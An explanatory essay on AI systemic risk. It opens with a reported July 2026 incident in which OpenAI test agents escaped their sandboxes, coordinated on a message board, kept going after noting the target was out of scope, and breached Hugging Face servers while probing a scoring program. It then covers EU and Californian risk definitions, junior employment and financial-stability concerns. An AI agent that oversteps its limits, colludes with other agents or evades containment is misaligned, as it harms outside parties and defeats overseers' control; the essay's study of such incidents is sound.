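In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were supposed to work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some got onto the internet and used an improvised message board to share their findings. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

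Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI came forward five days later.

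Some causes lie in the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that they cheated, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. In one training run behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and some had received rewards after doing so. During the attack, some agents reasoned that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on anyway. One hesitated over this, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead. A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

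The agents gained nothing from this. They were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, on the assumption that it would check how they had obtained each answer as well as whether the answer was right. OpenAI says its version didn't check how answers were obtained, and many of the agents already had the right answer.

Containment failed as well. The sandboxes depended on a shared internal service with limited internet access, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its customers get. It also was not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although it used them on most of its internal coding agents. It later estimated that those monitors, in their current form, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

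OpenAI's own decisions had left those gaps. The company reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do, much as testers elsewhere use models trained not to refuse. It also set tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that when agents were given impossible tasks, it was usually unintentional.

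Staff also had warnings. In late May, an internal team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Axios reports that an alert on 27 June led responders to the board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know the board existed. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. The security team had reduced the hazards it knew about in its own part of the system, but that did not prevent the harm.

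These events support the view that safety depends on the whole arrangement, including the instructions and controls around a model. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in this type of test, and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold for the same trained network. The figure is OpenAI's own, and a large reduction per agent may not be enough when agents help one another. If 20,000 agents are running and one in 20 would attack the systems around it, there are 1,000 attackers. A hundredfold reduction leaves ten, and any of them could leave instructions for the other agents.

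That is a reason to change the models as well. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The phishing argument is of little use here because it depends on the model lacking information about what it is helping with. Some of OpenAI's agents had that information and wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company. Narayanan and Kapoor did say that their argument was mainly about misuse by people, and no person misused the model here. OpenAI now trains models to stop when a task is broken, and it expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

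There is better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI let them continue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training, or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The account of the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

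METR, which employs two of the three investigators, has since called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that limits on the Act's reporting duty could let similar incidents go unreported.

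### Harm from arrangements that work

Including tools, staff and organisations in risk management helps explain why an AI deployment fails. But some deployments cause harm even when they work, for example if firms with secure, well-reviewed coding agents stop hiring beginners. People can trace a harm back to its causes, as they can with abusive images, only after someone has recognised the harm and connected it to particular products.

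The analysis also tends to cover only what happens inside the organisation. OpenAI's account covers its training methods, its security and how its staff responded to warnings. It does not address whether competition with other developers affected how much time those staff had, or how much there seemed to be to lose by stopping a test.

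## What "systemic risk" means and how laws narrow it

Researchers often use "systemic risk" in a sense that includes beginners losing jobs to coding agents that work well. Laws define the phrase differently, and those definitions determine what a company must look for. A developer can therefore comply with a law on systemic risk without giving much thought to jobs.

### Banks and platforms

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. When depositors fear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money. To pay them, the bank sells assets quickly, which lowers the price of those assets and weakens other banks that hold them. This can happen even if every bank has managed its own risks sensibly. The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 crisis to watch for such chain reactions. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes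 the board's founding regulation, which defines systemic risk as a risk of "disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy.

This definition covers a broad range of damage, but only when it comes about in a narrow set of ways. If half the banks in a country let the same AI model decide when to sell bonds, and they all sold on the same afternoon, financial regulators would treat that as a systemic risk. If 10,000 firms outside finance shared a faulty coding agent, that would count only if their losses threatened banks or markets.

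The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, has a list of systemic risks and no definition. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Hacker and colleagues, these companies must assess four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
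- harm related to gender-based violence, public health and children.

A large platform has to assess these risks whether it uses the newest AI or a ten-year-old ranking formula, but the law covers an AI model only when a service of that size uses it. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X, which then spread them. If a small app produced the same images, these duties would not apply until the images reached a large platform.

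### Two meanings in AI policy

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, uses "systemic risk" much as researchers do. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places effects on labour markets and human autonomy in the last group. It lists cyberattacks under malicious use. The report also notes that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently.

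Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it and the people who use them.

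The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. Under the AI Act, only developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce such risks, so the definition both describes a kind of harm and helps determine which companies must address it.

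Neither meaning covers a race between governments that shortens testing, although such a race could make several of the listed harms more likely. China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to covering geopolitical risk, since it lists foreign export restrictions among the risks to AI supply chains.

### What "specific" leaves out

The condition that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities excludes the most risks, though how many depends on how strictly one reads it. The strictest reading that Hacker and colleagues consider excludes any category of risk that older models also pose. That would exclude even cyberattacks, since older models can also help hackers. On the loosest reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from any ability that advanced models have, even writing text, which would include nearly everything. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a looser reading but conclude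 that an intermediate one fits the law best, under which a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than other models do.

Suppose an older model that anyone can download helps one would-be attacker in 1,000 succeed, and the newest model helps ten in 1,000. The newest model makes the risk ten times greater, so it qualifies. Now suppose that hiring tools wrongly reject 5% of applicants from a minority group, whichever of the two models they run on. If the tools screen a million such applicants, 50,000 people lose a fair chance at a job. However large this risk is, it doesn't qualify, because the newest model doesn't increase it.

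False statements by chatbots are a harder case. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found false information in 40% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 29% of GPT-4's. Both models are now old, but if newer models make fewer errors, the risk looks less specific to them. The total harm can still grow with use. At those rates, 10 million answers from the older model would include 4 million false ones, while 100 million from the better model would include 29 million. Readers may also be more likely to act on a false answer if it is well written and includes plausible references. Whether the risk has grown therefore depends on whether a regulator counts errors per answer, total errors or the damage they do.

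The condition also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. A model may pose a systemic risk under the AI Act this year and stop doing so next year because a competitor has released something stronger, even if the original model's users, faults and uses stay the same.

### What the Code of Practice requires

In the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, which is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the definition into a procedure. Every signatory to the chapter must assess four risks for each model it covers:

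- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer writes scenarios for each risk, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

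Signatories must also look for other risks. They compile a list of candidates based on five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and "economic security". They must also consider past incidents and information from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They then examine the nature and sources of each candidate and keep those that meet the Act's conditions.

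Job loss is not among the examples, though economic security comes close. The Code would give some support to a regulator who thought a developer should have considered jobs, since signatories recognise that they should project current adoption rates forward when they identify risks. But the developer decides which candidate risks qualify, and if it decides that one is not specific to advanced capabilities, it need not estimate how much harm that risk could do.

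The possible sources of risk in the Code extend well beyond the model. They include the number of users, the vulnerability of the society around the model, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. Capability tests alone cannot provide the information about potential misusers.

### How discrimination lost its place on the list

The four mandatory risks remain from a longer list in the first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024. The law firm Latham & Watkins counted six types of systemic risk in that draft, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought even that list was too weak (CDT, 2024). It objected that the term "large-scale" could make small minorities a lower priority, and that "illegal" discrimination was too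 narrow because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law would apply to these models.

In December, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues cut the list to five in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight and kept large-scale illegal discrimination. For discrimination, they had in mind models that help make high-stakes decisions about many people, and products that inherit a model's bias, but not deliberate misuse. They included economic stability only among further risks to consider, along with the single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, as when 10,000 firms share one coding agent.

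In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list as well. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reason, which was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address such risks better. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to whoever builds the system. That company has to reduce only the risks that its own design or technical information can reduce, and it may be unable to remove bias from a model it bought.
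- The Digital Services Act applies only if the developer also runs a very large platform or search engine.
- The Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, contains no duty to assess harm to fundamental rights.
- Data protection law does apply to some models, but regulators are still working out how.

CDT also pointed out that the outside assessors the draft required would examine only the risks the developer had selected. If a developer left out discrimination, the assessors would not have to check for it.

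The final Code reversed a little of this narrowing. The examples that signatories "will draw upon" include discrimination and the environment, which CDT had found missing from the third draft. A developer must therefore consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks, but it can drop discrimination at the next step. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers and the AI Office will consider such risks in practice.

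The drafters' approach rests on the assumption that the most advanced models do not make discrimination much worse, but the evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite findings that newer training methods reduce some explicit biases, while implicit bias appears to increase with model size in the Llama and OpenAI families. CDT cites research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African-American English even as they got better at understanding it. If the same is true of current models, discrimination could meet the Act's condition. The drafters might still have other reasons to keep it off the mandatory list, but they could not argue that it is unrelated to capability.

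### California's narrower term

Californian legislators chose a different term, "catastrophic risk", for SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

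- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

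The thresholds for damage are far below those in OpenAI's own framework, but the single-incident condition excludes a great deal. One criminal attack that used a model to destroy $1.1 billion of property could count, but 200 separate attacks that each destroyed $20 million would not, even though the total would be $4 billion.

### Two cases under six tests

Two hypothetical cases show how much these meanings differ. In the first, companies across the EU adopt AI agents that work as intended, and two million people lose their jobs over five years. In the second, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in software that 300 hospitals share. The gang plans and directs the attack, the hospitals lose their records for a week, and 60 patients die.

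| Definition or list | Mass job loss | Hospital cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial regulation | Only if it disrupts the financial system, for example through mass mortgage defaults | Only if it spreads to banks, markets or payments |
| Digital Services Act | No, unless it follows from one of the listed risks on a very large service | Only if a very large platform or search engine plays a part, for example by spreading malicious links |
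| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | No, it counts as malicious use |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Possibly, if the most advanced models make it much worse | Yes, if the most advanced models make such attacks much more likely or severe |
| Code of Practice | Not mandatory, though a developer could identify it under economic security | Mandatory to assess |
| SB 53 | No | Probably not while people direct the attack; yes if the model acts without meaningful oversight |

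The *International AI Safety Report* and the Code give almost opposite results, probably because they have different audiences. The report surveys evidence for governments, which are responsible for labour policy, while the Code is for developers. A dispute between two camps of experts probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and one of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter.

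Under the AI Act, job loss easily meets two of the three conditions. Two million lost jobs would have a significant impact on the EU market, and they would result from products that thousands of companies built on the models. The difficulty is again the third condition, that the risk be "specific" to the most advanced models. If older models that anyone can download would have eliminated 1.8 million of those jobs anyway, the most advanced models are responsible for only 200,000, and a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to them. If the older models would have eliminated only 200,000, that argument fails. Nobody could settle this by testing a model, because the answer depends on what employers would have done without it.

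The hospital attack shows a gap in SB 53. Its sixty deaths are above the threshold, but the clause on cyberattacks concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a gang was in charge. If the gang had told an agent to make money and left it alone, the same deaths would probably count. This distinction makes some sense, because existing criminal law already applies to the gang. But the harm is the same in both cases, and the developer could have reduced the danger in both with much the same safeguards.

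### Whether a legal duty needs a short list

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act ties systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of individual models. They argue that in finance, the concept concerns how parts of a system interact and fail together. Image generators that undress people in photographs have done widespread damage, though they are nowhere near the frontier of AI capability. Hacker and colleagues suggest four other criteria: the scale of the damage, whether it harms groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, whether anyone can reverse it, and how unpredictably it spreads.

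Hacker and colleagues would also delete the condition about the EU market, because discrimination and damage to democracy are serious even when they cost nobody money. This criticism seems less important in practice. Under the Act, a risk can affect the market because it harms fundamental rights or society, and a harm that reaches millions of people will nearly always have some economic effect. The condition also doesn't exclude job loss, the risk that supporters of a broad frame most often want included.

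The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow scope. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they regard the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the legal definition. Because estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass the EU's training threshold within a few years, they want the Commission to raise it or find another way to confine the duties to the most advanced models and the risks specific to them. They also want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would still be a small number for checking even a short list of risks at a dozen of the world's richest companies.

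Another argument for a short list is that a company must be able to tell in advance what the law requires. For every risk it identifies, a signatory has to define what would be unacceptable and how it would respond. For job loss, it would have to decide whether the limit is 10,000 jobs or a million, and how to attribute the losses among five developers whose models do similar work. The obvious safeguard would be to withhold a product because it is useful enough to replace workers. The resulting document would probably have no effect.

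Experience with the Digital Services Act partly supports this worry. Hacker and colleagues prefer its approach to the AI Act's, but they report other scholars' criticism that an open-ended list leaves the meaning of systemic risk to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. A broad duty can also lead to a narrow assessment if the company chooses what to examine. CDT cites an early analysis of the first risk reports, which found that the platforms concentrated on what users post and paid less attention to the design of their own services.

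But testability doesn't explain why the Code makes these four risks mandatory. They include harmful manipulation, even though Anthropic could not tell whether its own model's score on an influence test reflected a real danger. They don't include discrimination, which testers can measure with paired job applications and developers can partly correct. Testability is a convincing reason to leave out job loss but a rather weak one to leave out discrimination.

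Hacker and colleagues offer a compromise that would meet much of the case for a narrow definition. Lawmakers could define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models and companies have duties, with limits based on training, capability or company size. This would keep the list of duties short without implying that other harms are not systemic. Hacker and colleagues accept that such limits can spare small firms, give companies a clear rule and concentrate enforcement where it matters most. But their own criteria for systemic risk would do little to shorten the list, because all three harms they tested, discrimination, false information and damage to the climate, qualified. A regulator with 100 staff would still need some way to choose which risks to work on.

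### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied in the EU since 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office can enforce them against new models from August 2026 and against models already on the market from August 2027. It has had these powers over new models for about two months, so there has been little time for decisions or court rulings to settle what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

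The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing reduces the paperwork but does not prove compliance. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the list of mandatory risks could change.

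Some of the rules meant to cover what the Code leaves out will take effect later than the drafters expected. When the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list, they relied partly on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

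## How AI could harm the economy without any model failing

AI can damage an economy even if every model works as its maker intended. Employers may need fewer workers, a few suppliers may gain control of the market, thousands of firms may fail at once because they share technology, and investors may lose money they borrowed to build data centres. Economists and financial regulators already study all four, with mixed results.

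### Fewer jobs for beginners

If coding agents lead firms to hire fewer beginners, total employment may hardly change at first, because beginners are a small part of the workforce and firms do not have to lay anyone off. But if AI makes software much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that firms need more programmers than before.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such effects in records from ADP, an American payroll company. The records covered January 2021 to June 2026 and a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, divided them into five groups, and compared how employment had changed for workers of different ages since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

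They found no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

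Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was steepest in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly ask it for help. The gap remained when the economists excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in software hiring cannot explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and two of their own checks weaken the case. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but this halves to 9 points once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else could have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI could be best at the kind of knowledge people acquire in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real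 effect. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also only about 2 points in census data, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers who rarely see beginners find it harder to supervise and train them, so they may prefer to hire people with experience. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. It found that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers rank high on both scales, and electricians low. When the two factors are analysed separately, occupations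 high on either scale show a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to occupations far below them on that scale. When they are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears.

The timing gives this explanation some support. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting* (2026), found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found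 that AI had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and advertisements. Their figures also end in 2025, so they don't cover the effects of the more capable agents that followed. It seems likely that some office jobs have become harder to enter and that AI is part of the reason, but nobody knows how large a part. The remedy depends on this, because employers can learn to train remote beginners better, but that would do little for beginners whose work a machine now does.

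Before release, a developer can measure how many of a programmer's tasks its model can do, but not how many programmers employers will then want, because that depends on prices, demand and managers' decisions. The Stanford results suggest that a model designed to assist people might do less damage than one designed to replace them. But whether a model assists or replaces people is largely up to its users, who can have the same coding agent explain a bug to a beginner or fix it without her.

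### Control by a few suppliers

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger developer can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. Its customers adapt their software to the model and train their staff to use it, which makes switching expensive. The developer can then raise prices or impose worse terms even though its model works as well as ever.

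The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. The study considered how important those suppliers are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could replace a supplier.

Suppliers also depend on one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 deals since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. According to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish report on the same findings, most of the equity came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and the AI companies committed to buying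 services and chips. A developer that has promised years of spending to one supplier cannot easily move to a cheaper one, even if its own customers would benefit.

These deals are evidence of dependence, but they do not show that any supplier has used its position to raise prices. Competition may prevent that. If publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a customer facing a steep price rise has a close alternative. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are becoming more capable. But a firm that downloads a model still needs chips and a data centre, so a few companies could control the infrastructure that all models run on even if the market for models stays competitive.

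Testing a model can't show how much of the market its developer will hold or how hard it would be for customers to switch to a rival. A developer could make its product easier to replace without changing the model, for instance by letting customers take their records and settings with them, but the developers with the most customers would have the least reason to do so.

### When many firms fail together

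Many firms can fail together if they all depend on one model. Hacker and colleagues point out that this can also happen when firms use different models trained on similar data, because the models may react to events in the same way.

Suppose 50 investment funds use AI models from several developers, and each model sells a certain bond when its price falls by 5%. One fund's sale lowers the price by only a further 0.2%. If all 50 sell on the same afternoon, the price falls by roughly another 10%, and other investors who had borrowed to buy the bond may have to sell too. Every model has followed a sensible instruction, and testing one fund's model would have revealed only the 0.2% drop.

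The best-documented precedents involve ordinary software and cloud services. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that two Canadian regulators used a worldwide computer outage in July 2024 as a case study and put the losses at about $5.4 billion. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited more recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider.

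Attackers could cause the same kind of failure deliberately. The IMF found that in more than 70% of cases so far in 2026, software suppliers had almost no time to repair a flaw before someone exploited it. That share was 20 percentage points lower a year earlier (MyJoyOnline, *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). If hundreds of banks use the flawed software, all of them are exposed at once. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, has asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (The Record, *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*).

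None of these precedents involves many AI models making the same bad decision. Firms give a model different data, instructions and limits, so its mistakes may vary more between firms than the example of the 50 funds suggests. A shared supplier may also be more reliable than anything its customers could build. Suppose 1,000 banks run their own systems, and each system is down for 20 hours a year, at different times. If the banks move to a shared service that is down for five hours a year, their total downtime falls from 20,000 hours to 5,000. But all the banks are then down at the same time, and a customer whose card fails can no longer use an account at another bank. Whether the shared service is safer depends on how much more harm an outage does when it affects every bank at once.

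The Financial Stability Board told the G20 in October 2025 that dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour were among the hardest AI risks to monitor, partly because of limited data and a lack of transparency (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

Developers could help more with common failure than with jobs or market power. Before release, a developer could give several models the same thousand loan applications and count how often they make the same mistakes. If its own model has a fault, the developer can fix it for every customer at once. But it cannot see how many banks use its competitors' models for the same decision, or the instructions those banks have given them.

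### If AI earns less than investors expect

Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, expecting AI revenue to repay the debt. That revenue might fall short even if the models work well. The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies have planned, or may produce smaller economic gains than they hope. If someone found a way to train an equally good model for a tenth of the cost, users would benefit, but lenders who had financed the data centres might not get their money back.

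Deals between AI companies could spread the losses. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $15 billion on the cloud company's services. The cloud company borrows $12 billion to build a data centre, expecting to repay the loan from that spending. If the developer fails to attract customers, the cloud company loses both its investment and the expected revenue, but still owes the $12 billion. The IMF reviewed 14 deals on a much larger scale. If the AI companies in those deals paid 20% less than they had promised, their suppliers would lose $280 billion in expected revenue, nearly as much as the deals provided in equity.

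Hyperscalers now account for 10% of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to the IMF. Rating agencies consider these bonds relatively safe. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of the total from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hyperscalers also have commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts their total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion.

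Investors have also borrowed more. In a letter that the FSB (2026) published in August, Bailey warned that borrowing in stock markets, high valuations and optimism about AI could together worsen a fall in prices. Realtid describes a case the IMF used as an illustration, in which the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money in July on AI investments bought largely with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell. Forced sales like these can start the same kind of chain reaction as a bank run.

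The wider economy would also suffer, because AI spending has helped offset the effects of the war in the Middle East. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that the IMF expects world growth of 3.1% this year and thinks weaker AI investment would remove a key source of it.

The IMF has changed its assessment because of debt. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said that companies had financed the AI boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. Shareholders can lose their whole investment without bankrupting anyone else, but a borrower that defaults may bankrupt its lender.

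Even so, banks may be able to absorb the losses. The IMF tested them against a hypothetical downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, and found that their capital remained robust overall, although banks with 22% of global banking assets had weak capital, up from 18% in the previous year's test. Worries about AI companies have already helped to push major share indices down by around 4–6% over three months, with limited effects on other markets, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. However, a fall of that size reveals little about what would happen after a fall of 40%. On the day it published its report, the Bank of England also announced lower capital requirements for British lenders, which suggests it did not expect an imminent banking crisis.

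A developer can find out before release whether a model is better than the last one, but not whether customers will pay enough to cover the developer's debts. Improving the model could increase the losses if it made existing data centres unnecessary. Borrowing less would reduce the risk more directly, and the company's finance department would make that decision.

### Losing influence along with work

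Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could eventually lose political power if they slowly lose their work to AI. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Employers have to offer acceptable conditions because workers can leave, and governments cannot completely ignore the public because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

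Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control over their future as AI replaces workers, even if every AI system does what it is told. They count this as an existential catastrophe. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI gets faster decisions, and a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Each choice can be sensible on its own, but the effects may reinforce one another. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies rather than from wages has a reason to loosen rules when those companies ask, which helps them replace more workers.

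In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Hacker's co-authors, argues that a catastrophe need not come from one powerful system. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption could gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock that it would once have survived. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could lose influence without such a shock, even in a rich and peaceful country.

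Pensioners are a serious counterexample to the idea that influence depends on work. They do little paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians compete for their support. People who lost their jobs to AI would keep the same rights. But many people own very little, and both rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them. Those institutions might have little reason to keep doing so if they no longer needed the public.

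AI might also give people more influence. An assistant that served its user's interests could read a 900-page bill, explain how it would affect her and help her object. That would be valuable, but companies and governments would have assistants too, probably better ones. And even if hers helped her make her case, the government might not have any new reason to listen.

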